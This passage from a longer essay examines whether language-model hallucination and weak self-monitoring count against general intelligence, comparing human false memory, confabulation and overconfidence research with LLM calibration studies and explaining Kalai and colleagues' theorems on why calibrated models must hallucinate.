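Burnell and colleagues make self-monitoring a separate requirement by including metacognition among their ten faculties. The other nine are perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Metacognition requires a system to know its own abilities and limits, to monitor itself, and to use what it notices to correct errors or change strategy. Monitoring includes calibrated confidence, noticing errors and judging where a piece of information came from. Their list has no separate item for hallucination,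 but a model that often presents guesses as facts would do badly on monitoring.

They propose comparing machines with people in three stages. Evaluators first test a system on a wide range of tasks for each faculty, using unpublished questions that an independent party has audited. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education then does the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the evaluators work out what percentage of the people the system beats in each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentages, one for each faculty. For example, a system might beat 95 per cent of people at reasoning and 30 per cent at metacognition.

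Burnell and colleagues hold that lagging behind humans in even one faculty would clearly show that a system cannot match the generality of human intelligence. On this view, strength in one faculty cannot make up for weakness in another, which is a problem if "lagging" means scoring below the median. If the ten faculties were statistically independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities are correlated, so the real share is larger, but most people would still be below the median in something, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. A low score in metacognition could count against a machine only if it were lower than the scores of people who clearly are generally intelligent.

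The paper profiles hypothetical systems, because several of the faculties do not yet have good tests. To get such tests, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a contest in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, with $200,000 in prizes, a track for metacognition and results due on 1 June. One entry in that track, *Prajna-Bench* (2026), scored seven models between 0.30 and 0.58 on its own scale, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked highest. Placing those models in DeepMind's profile would also require human scores on the same questions.

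Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at DeepMind (2023) had already connected generality with knowing one's limits. Their paper *Position*, which introduced the "Levels of AGI", calls metacognitive abilities key prerequisites of generality. Its two examples are learning new tasks and knowing when to ask a human for clarification or assistance. Reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for the second, which depends on whether a system asks at the right moments.

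Morris and colleagues also require reliability, but as a matter of degree. They reply to the Noema essay that if a model can write code or do mathematics but "is not reliably correct", its performance is not yet good enough. A system reaches their "Competent AGI" level if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 they placed ChatGPT and its rivals one level lower, at "Emerging AGI", citing factuality tasks as an example of where the models fell short. They also discuss Marcus's 2022 definition, which requires reliability "comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". A defender of the parity argument could accept that wording, since a machine that erred only as much as people do would meet it.

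*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, published by the consultancy Forrester in September 2026, uses a four-stage definition of general intelligence. The first stage requires a system to identify gaps in its own knowledge, but not to fill them reliably. Forrester concluded that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached this stage. Its evidence that Astra could identify such gaps came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, where the model noticed what it was missing and adjusted. Games give quick feedback when a strategy fails, so success at them is weak evidence that a model can recognise gaps in its knowledge of law or history.

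### What an agent loses if it cannot tell what it knows

These definitions mostly list self-monitoring as one human ability among others, so one could object that a machine need not have every human ability. A functional argument for requiring self-monitoring does not rely on resemblance to humans. An agent working on a long task can check a step, ask someone or stop. Each of these takes time or money, so the agent cannot do them at every step and has to choose when to do them. A good choice depends on how likely the agent is to be wrong at that step. Without any information about this, it can only follow a fixed rule or choose at random.

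Small error rates compound over long tasks, as in the earlier twenty-step example. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes only about 37 per cent ($0.99^{100}$) of tasks with 100 independent steps. To complete 90 per cent, it would need to get each step right 99.9 per cent of the time, which means making a tenth as many mistakes.

Knowing where mistakes are likely can achieve more than that. Suppose a task has 100 steps and all the agent's mistakes come from ten hard ones, each with a 10 per cent chance of error. With no checks, the agent completes about 35 per cent of its tasks. If it can make ten perfect checks but picks the steps at random, it will check only one hard step on average and complete about 39 per cent. If it can tell which steps are hard, it can check all ten and complete every task. Its average reliability per step before checking is 99 per cent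 in all three cases, so knowing that average would not help it decide which steps to check. For that it needs discrimination as well as calibration.

A model also has to act on its confidence. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, the blogger zxsimon points out that a model trained to report well-calibrated confidence might still not use it when deciding what to do next. zxsimon suggests letting a model bet on its answers or abstain, so that its choices reveal its confidence. Only this revealed confidence matters to the functional argument, because a stated doubt prevents no errors unless it leads to a check.

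The 37 per cent figure is an illustration, not a forecast for any real system. Real mistakes cluster in fewer runs when one early misunderstanding causes most of the errors in a run. More runs then have no errors, so the success rate is higher than the formula predicts. Many mistakes are harmless, and others become apparent when a later step fails. But a false statement that an agent writes into its notes can mislead it for the rest of the task.

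Even with realistic numbers, the argument supports only the practical claim that an agent cannot be good at long tasks unless its errors are extremely rare or are caught, either by the agent or by something else. It does not show that self-monitoring is part of the meaning of "general intelligence".

### Catching errors from outside

Mathematics gives the best case for outside checking. In the programming language Lean, a proof can be written precisely enough for a small program to verify every step. If a model writes its proof in Lean, a sceptic can run the checker without knowing how confident the model was or whether it had any sense of its own limits.

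With such a checker, a model can largely make up for unreliability by making more attempts. Suppose each of its attempts at a proof independently has a 1 per cent chance of success. Five hundred attempts then have a 99 per cent chance of including a correct proof, and the checker will pick it out even if the model is equally confident in all five hundred.

Researchers disagree about whether a model deserves credit for answers it gets right with the help of tools. Hendrycks and colleagues would say it doesn't. They disable tools when they test for hallucination, and they call reliance on web search a "capability contortion", meaning a strength that hides a weakness. Reynolds similarly says that if a model answers well with a database and hallucinates without one, the good score was measuring the database. Burnell and colleagues prefer to evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools,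 because that is what people will use. They admit that this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. The software around a model can change its score substantially. Forrester reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the test organisers' software and 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's own, which improved its memory.

The fairest way to compare machines with humans is to give both the same tools, as Burnell and colleagues propose. Human reliability also depends heavily on notes, reference books and colleagues who read drafts. Testing without tools measures only how much of a system's reliability remains when tools cannot help.

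External checks often cannot catch a system's errors. In mathematics, Lean verifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement captures the original question. Software tests catch only the failures that someone thought to test for, and a search engine may return a page that repeats the error. For many ordinary judgements, no checker exists or its answer comes too late. No program can verify, for example, that a summary of a contract has kept the clause that will matter in a dispute, or that a patient's vague symptoms are harmless. A human expert can often help, but an expert's time is expensive, so the system still has to decide which steps to have checked. When chatbots invented meanings for "PGGB", a search might have turned up several candidates, but only the user knew which one was meant, and a chatbot would have had to notice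 its own uncertainty before it could ask.

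## How human errors of memory, confidence and consistency compare

The parity argument rests only on the fact that people make confident mistakes. Experiments are needed to determine whether people make them about as often as models do, and whether human mistakes are as easy to foresee and correct. Psychologists have studied such human errors for decades, and since 2023 several groups have given people and language models the same tasks.

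### False memories in healthy people

Roediger and McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, revived a method that James Deese had used in 1959. Volunteers studied lists of 12 words, such as "bed", "rest" and "awake", all associated with a word missing from the list, in this case "sleep". When they wrote down the words they remembered, they included the missing word 40 per cent of the time, and they later identified it with high confidence as a word they had studied. In a second experiment with more and longer lists, they wrote down the missing word 55 per cent of the time.

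The size of the effect depends heavily on the list. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott, in *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, tested 36 lists and found that at least 60 per cent of people falsely recalled "sleep" and "window", but only 10 per cent falsely recalled "king". Someone who has seen these norms can predict which false memory a list will produce and roughly how often.

Large language models do much better than people on this test. de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, gave twelve lists to six open models from 2024, then asked about one word at a time. People accept about 70 per cent of the missing words from these lists. The three larger models accepted about 1 per cent or fewer, and the small Gemma 2 9B accepted 20 per cent. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model accepted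 11 per cent of the missing words and 5 per cent of other words it had not seen.

However, the lists stayed in the models' input throughout the conversation, so the models could consult them for every answer. A human volunteer who could look at the list would also do well. When a model makes up a birthday, it is drawing on what it learned in training, and it cannot go back to the training text to check. The word-list scores therefore provide little evidence about hallucination.

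*The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) comes closer to identifying a common cause. It tested an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar. A word counted as "remembered" if its numbers were close enough to those of the studied words. A cutoff strict enough to reject every unrelated word still let through 58 per cent of the related words that had not been studied. The paper compares this with a human figure of 55 per cent, but that figure is for recall, and people accept such words more often when they only have to recognise them, so the close match is partly luck. The result does suggest that storing words by meaning is enough to produce this kind of error, even if human and machine memory have nothing else in common.

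### Confabulation after brain injury

Some brain injuries cause much more severe false memories, known as confabulation. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* describes a retired psychiatrist who was in hospital after an aneurysm ruptured. She believed she worked there and repeatedly left therapy sessions to see her patients. Such injuries can leave other mental abilities intact. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of studies of brain damage, notes that patients typically recount their false memories with conviction, and that some clinicians call confabulation "honest lying".

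In *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues (2017) screened patients with a 60-question interview. It included questions that an ordinary person couldn't answer, such as what the patient did on 13 March 1985 or what the made-up word "adikapo" means. Most people would say that they don't know, but confabulating patients may answer anyway, much as the chatbots did when Kalai and colleagues asked them about PGGB.

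Spontaneous confabulation is probably the closest human parallel to hallucination, but it is rare even among people with brain injuries. The hospital's neuropsychology service treated about 500 patients during the two-year study, and the researchers started with 24 who confabulated spontaneously. Confabulators also need continuous supervision. They are good evidence that someone can make frequent false statements and still be intelligent, which was David Duffy's point on Daily Nous, but we can't infer from them how reliable a healthy person is.

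### Overconfidence, and forecasters who avoid it

In 1977 Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked people whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. People were right 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, but their average confidence was 68 per cent. The gap was smaller on easier questions, and people who got more than about 80 per cent right tended to be underconfident. Psychologists call this pattern the hard–easy effect. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reviewed the research with Lawrence Phillips a few years later, and overconfidence on difficult questions was among the most common findings.

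Don Moore and Paul Healy distinguished three kinds of overconfidence in 2008. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, overplacement is an exaggerated belief that you are better than others, and overprecision is being too certain that you know the truth. A person can show one without another. For example, a student who is sure she failed an exam she passed has underestimated her score but is too certain of her estimate. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that asking "How sure are you that this answer is correct?" cannot separate overestimation from overprecision. Their own tests of models have the same limit.

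Weather forecasters are the best-known exception to human overconfidence. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found in the 1970s that when American forecasters gave a 70 per cent chance of rain, it rained about 70 per cent of the time. Forecasters make the same kind of judgement every day, state it as a number and soon find out whether it rained. Someone who takes a general-knowledge quiz once has none of these advantages. Overconfidence is therefore partly a result of the conditions in which people make judgements.

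### Inconsistent choices and probabilities

People also give inconsistent answers, even with all the information in front of them. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. In one group, 72 per cent preferred a programme that would save 200 people for certain to one with a one-third chance of saving everyone. When a second group read the same options described in terms of deaths, only 22 per cent chose the certain one. Because each group saw only one version, this framing effect shows that wording influences people, but not that any one person contradicted herself.

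Preference reversals show that people's choices can be inconsistent with the prices they set. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a larger prize. Of 173 people, 127 put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. People also make logical errors, such as the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman told 142 students about Linda, who had been concerned with social justice at university. 85 per cent thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

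Language models make similar errors. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, cite earlier experiments in which framing changed GPT-3.5's choices and several models gave probabilities that broke the rules of probability.

However, these findings are not closely comparable to the three different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai. The human experiments use a suggestive description or ask about value in two different ways, whereas DeepSeek-V3 received the same factual question three times. People can also stay consistent by remembering their earlier answers, which a chatbot cannot do in a new conversation unless its software passes those answers on. A fairer test would be to ask people the same question again after they had forgotten their first answer.

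### The same tasks for people and chatbots

Cash and colleagues ran five studies between November 2023 and March 2025. In the first two, people and chatbots predicted the results of American football games and the winners of the Oscars. The third was a drawing game with 20 sketches to identify. The last two were trivia games, one about popular culture and the other about an unnamed university whose data were not online. Each trivia question had two possible answers. In the last three studies, the players predicted their score before the main round and estimated it again afterwards.

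| Task | Player | Correct | Predicted before | Estimated after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (20) | People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| Popular culture (22) | People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |
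| University (30) | People | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 |

Neither people nor chatbots made consistently fewer errors. The averages make people look better calibrated than they were. In the popular-culture game, people's average prediction was within half a question of their average score, but only because the errors of overconfident and underconfident people cancelled out. The typical person's prediction was off by 3.5 questions, and Claude Sonnet 3.5's was off by 2.2. Across all five studies, Cash and colleagues made 24 such comparisons between a chatbot and people. The chatbot's estimate was closer in 13, equally close in four and further off in seven.

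The trivia games do not show who hallucinates more, because the players had to choose an answer to every question. A wrong answer may be a guess the player would have preferred not to make.

*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compared people with a language model on judgement rather than knowledge. Fifty non-experts rated Italian news sites as reliable or unreliable, and a system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash rated 27 of the same sites. Both chose and ranked five criteria, looked at the homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. The people did no better than chance at matching the ratings of NewsGuard, a company that employs trained reviewers. The system caught every unreliable site but also rejected many reliable ones, including 77 per cent of those that the people considered reliable.

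This appears to be the experiment that Quattrociocchi, who co-wrote the paper, later cited with his colleagues against Chen and colleagues. It gives less support than they suggested to their claim that people often withheld judgement where models gave confident verdicts. Its main results are two-way verdicts and rankings of criteria, which cannot show this. The verdicts that often matched came from a larger test, which compared six models with professional raters on 2,286 English-language sites. The smaller experiment did find a difference in method. The system usually ranked transparency about ownership among its top three criteria, as a professional fact-checker might, while people paid more attention to tone and writing style.

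### Which questions go wrong

Errors do less harm when people can predict them. People could often have predicted ChatGPT-4's errors in the sketching game, because it and the human players tended to do badly on the same words. The correlation between their success rates was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match. For the university questions, the correlations between people and the four chatbots ranged from 0.50 to 0.71. For popular culture, none was above 0.21, which could easily be chance with only 22 questions. Most pairs of chatbots, however, did badly on the same popular-culture questions. A person's sense of what is difficult is therefore an unreliable guide to where a chatbot will fail, and another chatbot's mistakes may be a better one.

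A model could also warn users itself by lowering its confidence on hard questions. Michael and colleagues tested this in 11 models by asking them to guess the age at which someone would die, given the person's sex and an age they had already reached. The models also gave the probability that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The correct probabilities came from American life tables. For the one-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34 per cent, while the correct probability was 10 per cent. For the 20-year margin, their confidence was 81 per cent and the correct probability was 92 per cent. Confidence rose as the margin widened, but only a little over half as much as it should have.

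This is the human hard–easy effect, but it is weak evidence that people and models think alike. The effect will appear in any system whose confidence follows accuracy imperfectly, because confidence then rises and falls less than accuracy does. It was also much weaker in the five models that Michael and colleagues classed as reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those models averaged 54 per cent for both confidence and accuracy, while the six chat models averaged 67 per cent for confidence and 53 per cent for accuracy. Michael and colleagues did not test people on these questions.

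### Confidence in wrong answers

Cash and colleagues measured discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is chance level. On the sketches, people scored 0.79, ChatGPT-4 0.76 and Gemini 1.5 Flash 0.74. Gemini's confidence therefore tended to be higher for its few correct answers, even though it estimated that it had identified 14 sketches and had identified fewer than one on average.

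On popular culture, people scored 0.50 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 0.65, but this is a weak test of whether people can tell when they are wrong. They got 11.5 questions right out of 22, and guessing would have got them 11. If nearly all their answers were guesses, they had almost no basis for being more confident in some than in others. Cash and colleagues acknowledge that this measure depends partly on how well the participant does at the task. The sketches are a better test, and people did about as well as the chatbots on them.

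Confidence ratings can be much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in professional exams. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure*, four systems gave high confidence to between 88 and 94 per cent of their wrong answers, so the ratings would have given a nurse almost no warning of errors. On questions from American medical exams, *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that models stated confidence above 80 per cent whether they were right or wrong. The probabilities they assigned to the answer options were more useful, because they were often spread over several options when the answer was wrong.

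How researchers ask for confidence affects the comparison between models and people. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) found that asking for confidence separately from the answer reduced overconfidence and made models respond to difficulty more as people do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, likewise concludes that results vary with the task, the model and the method of asking. A single number for overconfidence is therefore about as uninformative for models as it is for people.

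### Learning from mistakes

After the sketching game, people lowered their estimates slightly and their typical error fell from 3.0 sketches to 2.4. ChatGPT-4 raised its estimate by almost three sketches, although it had done no better than it predicted. Cash and colleagues suggest that people notice how hard an answer was to find, and that chatbots have no such experience. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) calls this a limitation "not observed in humans".

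People's estimates of their own performance did not improve in the popular-culture game, where they ended up expecting to do worse than chance. Claude Haiku 3.5's estimates improved in both games it played, so not all language models fail to improve. No player received feedback during the main rounds, so the studies tested whether players learned from doing the task, not from correction.

De Langis and colleagues used a card-sorting game to test how well language models correct their mistakes. The player must work out whether to sort by colour, shape or number, and is told after each card whether the choice was right. The rule changes without warning. Adults typically need about two cards to find the new rule and get 70 to 80 per cent right overall. The six open models tested got between 27 and 44 per cent right and did not improve as they received more feedback on a rule. The researchers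 excluded reasoning models and did not ask for step-by-step answers, because the human version requires quick responses. Their result is a poor guide to current systems such as GPT-6 Astra, which adjusted to the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3.

Feedback can help even people with severe confabulation. Triviño and colleagues gave ten patients nine memory sessions over three weeks. The therapist pointed out every error, showed the original material again and told patients that not answering was better than guessing. Average confabulations on a standard set of tests fell from 30.0 to 8.1, while they rose from 29.9 to 35.5 in ten patients awaiting treatment. Correct answers almost doubled in the treated group and the number of unanswered questions hardly changed, so the improvement did not come simply from answering less often. The trial was small and not randomized, but the effect was large, and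 relatives also noticed improvements at home.

A chatbot can use a correction for the rest of a conversation, but the conversation does not change its weights. The correction is lost afterwards unless the surrounding software saves it or the developer uses it in training. A person who learns to check for a particular kind of mistake can keep doing so in the next job.

The chatbots in the studies by Cash and colleagues and by Loru and colleagues all date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them. Gemini 1.5 Flash's low scores are now mainly of historical interest. Reasoning models' good results on the life-expectancy questions suggest that some of the gaps have narrowed, but there are no human scores on the same questions to show how current models compare with people.

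### Which humans to compare

Cash and colleagues compared average people with some of the best chatbots available, and they admit that the most self-aware people might have been a fairer match. The choice of people can reverse the result. In Loru and colleagues' experiment, Gemini agreed with NewsGuard more than the 50 volunteers did, but the models have serious faults when compared with NewsGuard's own reviewers. For example, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick rejected about a third of the sites that the reviewers considered reliable.

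*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* compared models with neuroscientists at judging which of two abstracts reported a study's real findings. The models were more accurate, and both groups were right more often when they were more confident. Expertise improves calibration most when experts get quick feedback, as weather forecasters do.

Access to information affects these comparisons as much as skill does. In the word-list test, the models could consult the lists while people worked from memory, and Cash and colleagues chose trivia questions that were hard or impossible to look up. Neither arrangement is typical of work. A nurse who is unsure of a dose can check a reference book, so a hospital considering a chatbot should compare it with a nurse who can use the book, and should let the chatbot search as well.

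The parity argument can use a lower standard, an ordinary adult working from memory. The argument still holds if a forecaster would be better calibrated or a nurse with a book would make fewer mistakes. But meeting this standard for general intelligence would not make the model reliable enough for the nurse's job.

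## Whether hallucination is mathematically unavoidable

Developers often train new language models from scratch, which nobody can do with a person, so it matters whether better training could eliminate hallucination. Some theorists have used statistics to work out how often a pretrained model must state falsehoods. Others have used the theory of computation to argue that every possible program must get something wrong. Their proofs are sound but cover less than the papers' titles suggest.

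### Why good prediction produces false statements

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) starts from the difference between predicting text and stating facts. Its example is a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday because of its good reviews. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful. But if a model made up whole sentences of this kind, almost all would be false, because most people did not eat that food in that place on that day. A model that predicts text well will still produce such sentences about as often as people write them.

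Kalai and Vempala call these facts arbitrary, because nobody could work them out from the rest of the training text. Systematic facts, such as 572 being smaller than 120,523, follow from rules that a model can learn, and there is no statistical reason for it to hallucinate about them.

How often a model hallucinates about arbitrary facts depends on how many of them the training text leaves out. Nobody can count these directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate their share. Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 statements about people's lunches, and 500 of them appear only once. Each of those 500 would have been new to someone who had read only the other 999. This suggests the next statement also has about a 50 per cent chance of being new.

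A pretrained model that matches this text must give about half of its probability to lunches it has never read about. It has no way to distinguish the ones that happened from the far more numerous ones that didn't, so about half of its statements about lunches will be false. Kalai and Vempala prove this for training text with no errors and at most one fact per document. Their analysis leaves out prompts and answers such as "I don't know". They warn that the result "should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable", because post-training can change the model's behaviour.

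### Using a model as a classifier

Kalai and colleagues extended the result to prompts, abstention and other kinds of error. Their main idea is that any language model can double as a classifier that separates valid statements from false ones. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a high enough probability and rejects it otherwise. Where valid and false statements are hard to tell apart, the classifier will make mistakes, and the theorem turns those mistakes into a minimum rate of false output. It uses these quantities:

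- $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of valid texts and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible but false ones. $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of texts in each.
- $p$ is the probability distribution that the training text comes from. It gives no probability to false texts.
- $\hat{p}$ is the model's own distribution, so $\hat{p}(x)$ is the probability that the model generates the text $x$.
- $\text{err}$ is the model's error rate, the probability that a text it generates is false.
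- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the classifier's error rate ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The classifier accepts $x$ if $\hat{p}(x) > 1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Half of its test items come from $p$, and the other half are false texts picked at random.
- $\delta$ is the gap between how often the model generates texts that the classifier accepts and how often those texts occur in $p$. If $T$ is the set of accepted texts, $\delta = |\hat{p}(T) - p(T)|$.

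Theorem 1 is then

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

The factor of two comes from how the test weights its items. If the classifier accepts a false text, the model generates that text with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, but the text makes up only $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's.

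If the classifier rejects valid texts, the argument relies on $\delta$. Suppose the rejected valid texts make up 10 per cent of $p$, and so 5 per cent of the test. If $\delta$ is zero, the model must also generate rejected texts 10 per cent of the time. The model gives each rejected valid text a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so together they have a probability of at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$, and the rest of the 10 per cent must come from false texts.

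Suppose, for example, that the training distribution always gives a certain person's true birthday, but the model never saw it. There are 364 false dates and two valid answers, the true date and "I don't know". If the model spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates, each gets 1/365, which is just below the cutoff of 1/364. The classifier therefore rejects everything. It gets every valid item wrong and every false item right, and its error rate is one half. Since $\delta$ is zero, by the theorem the model's error rate must be at least $1 - 2/364$, or 99.5 per cent. Its actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7 per cent.

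A model that always answers "I don't know" has an error rate of zero. Its classifier does no better, since it still rejects the true date. But the model always generates a text that the classifier accepts and that never occurs in $p$, so $\delta$ is 1. The right-hand side is then slightly below zero, so the theorem doesn't require any errors.

Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small because it penalises low probability on the actual next token. If a model generated the accepted texts too rarely or too often, multiplying all their probabilities by the same number and rescaling would reduce the penalty. Good training should already have made such a simple improvement. A small $\delta$ is a weak condition, because even a model that gives every text the same probability has a $\delta$ of zero.

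Theorem 1 does not depend on how the model works inside, but the size of the classifier's error does. Kalai and colleagues give the example of trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and predict each word from the previous two. To continue "She lost it and was completely out of", or the same sentence with "He", a trigram model uses only the words "out of". It makes the same prediction in both cases, so it fails to choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time on average. More capable models that use the whole sentence can avoid this error, but they cannot work out a birthday that follows no pattern.

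### Facts that appear only once

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues replace the classifier's error with a quantity that a developer could count. They call a question a singleton if its answer appears exactly once in the training data. The singleton rate, $\text{sr}$, is the number of singletons divided by $N$, the number of training examples. Suppose eight examples give Einstein's birthday and two others each give the birthday of a different obscure person. Two of the three birthday questions are singletons, but the singleton rate is 20 per cent because there are ten examples.

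In the supplement, Kalai and colleagues use the fact that a model learns nothing about an arbitrary answer it has not seen. They can therefore treat a missing birthday as if it were picked at random after training. However the classifier labels the 365 dates, it will on average get half of the test items about that person wrong. Doubling the overall error from such items gives roughly the probability that a question asks for an unseen birthday, which Turing's method estimates from the singletons.

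Theorem 3 states that, with at least 99 per cent probability,

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $m$ is the number of possible wrong answers to whichever question has the fewest. For birthdays $m$ is 364, so the second term is about 0.5 percentage points. The third term allows for chance in the sample and shrinks as the training set grows. Kalai and colleagues also construct a model with a $\delta$ of zero whose error rate stays below a slightly higher limit. With a singleton rate of 20 per cent and a $\delta$ of zero, the formulas give these results:

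| Birthday examples in training | Correction for chance (percentage points) | Minimum error rate for any such model | Upper limit for the constructed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3 | none | 32.9% |
| 1 million | 11.8 | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 1.5 | 18.0% | 20.1% |

With 10,000 examples the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. A model trained on that few examples may still well get a fifth of birthdays wrong, but the theorem is too loose to prove it. The minimum rises above zero at about 330,000 examples and approaches about 19.5 per cent as the training set grows, because the second term does not shrink. The theorem also proves nothing about true-or-false questions, because with only one wrong answer the second term is 2, or 200 percentage points.

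The constructed model also shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem. It memorises every birthday it sees. For everyone else, it abstains exactly as often as the training distribution does and otherwise picks a date at random. It has learned how often writers admit ignorance, but the facts they lack are different from the facts missing from its training data, since an obituary writer, for example, knows a birthday that the model never saw.

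Adding more text does not necessarily lower the singleton rate, because it brings in new obscure people as well as more mentions of familiar ones. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many such collections, the share of items that appear once stays roughly constant as the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicate documents, which can turn repeated facts into singletons.

The bound does not explain some well-known hallucinations, such as invented references. Books and articles usually appear in many places, such as catalogues, reference lists and their writers' web pages, so few of them should be singletons. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks may store such facts less reliably than a database would, a fault that better engineering could reduce.

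### Tests of the singleton bound

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in models whose training data they controlled. They trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 film records listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of singletons rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent. A final figure well below 100 per cent is consistent with the bound because the models also matched the true distribution less closely as singletons became more common.

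Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small transformer models on invented biographies, repeating some of the biographies to make the models less well calibrated. For T5-small, at a singleton rate of 28 per cent, repeating 5 per cent of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucination by about 40 per cent. The same late repetition made two GPT-2 models hallucinate more, but repetition at the start of training reduced their hallucination by 8 to 10 per cent.

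These results support the general relationship. Worse calibration lowers the theorem's minimum hallucination rate, but the GPT-2 models show that it does not itself prevent hallucination. Miao and Kearns also found that the relationship's strength varied too much between models to predict a hallucination rate from the bound. Developers of commercial models rarely publish their training data, so the 20 per cent used here is an illustration, not a measurement of any chatbot.

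### Answering from a list and abstaining otherwise

Kalai and colleagues describe a simple program that never hallucinates. It looks up answers in a database of questions with correct answers, such as the chemical symbol for gold, uses a calculator for arithmetic such as 3 + 8, and answers "I don't know" to everything else. This is consistent with Theorem 1 because the program abstains much more often than the people who wrote the training text, which makes $\delta$ large.

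The program is proof that hallucination is avoidable in principle, but the program is extremely narrow. A broad model could likewise answer when it has good grounds and abstain otherwise. Post-training can teach this because its goal is no longer to imitate the training text. Kalai and colleagues conclude that we should expect a model that has stopped hallucinating to be poorly calibrated.

That conclusion sounds worse than it is, because the theorem uses "calibrated" in an unusual sense. It compares how often the model writes certain things with how often they appear in the training distribution, rather than comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy. Suppose a model answers "I don't know" when asked for a stranger's birthday and, if pressed, gives any particular date a 1 in 365 chance. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but the model is not calibrated in the theorem's sense,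 because it writes "I don't know" where the training text would give a date. Avoiding hallucination therefore does not require a model to misjudge its chances of being right.

The usual evidence on this point is a pair of graphs from OpenAI. On a multiple-choice exam, the pretrained version of GPT-4 gave probabilities that closely matched how often it was right, and post-training made the match worse. Kalai and Vempala reprint the graphs but note that multiple-choice calibration is not the kind they study. The graphs show that post-training can damage ordinary calibration, but they don't show that it must.

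### Saying something new

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that giving up calibration is not enough to avoid hallucination in Kalai and Vempala's original setting. Suppose there are at most 1,000 true statements and a million unseen ones, and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Each unseen statement then has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true. Spreading probability over many of them doesn't help, because nearly all are false, and neither does concentrating on one, because nothing indicates which to choose. The only safe model is one that never innovates, meaning that it gives no probability to statements outside its training data. Collecting more data does not change this.

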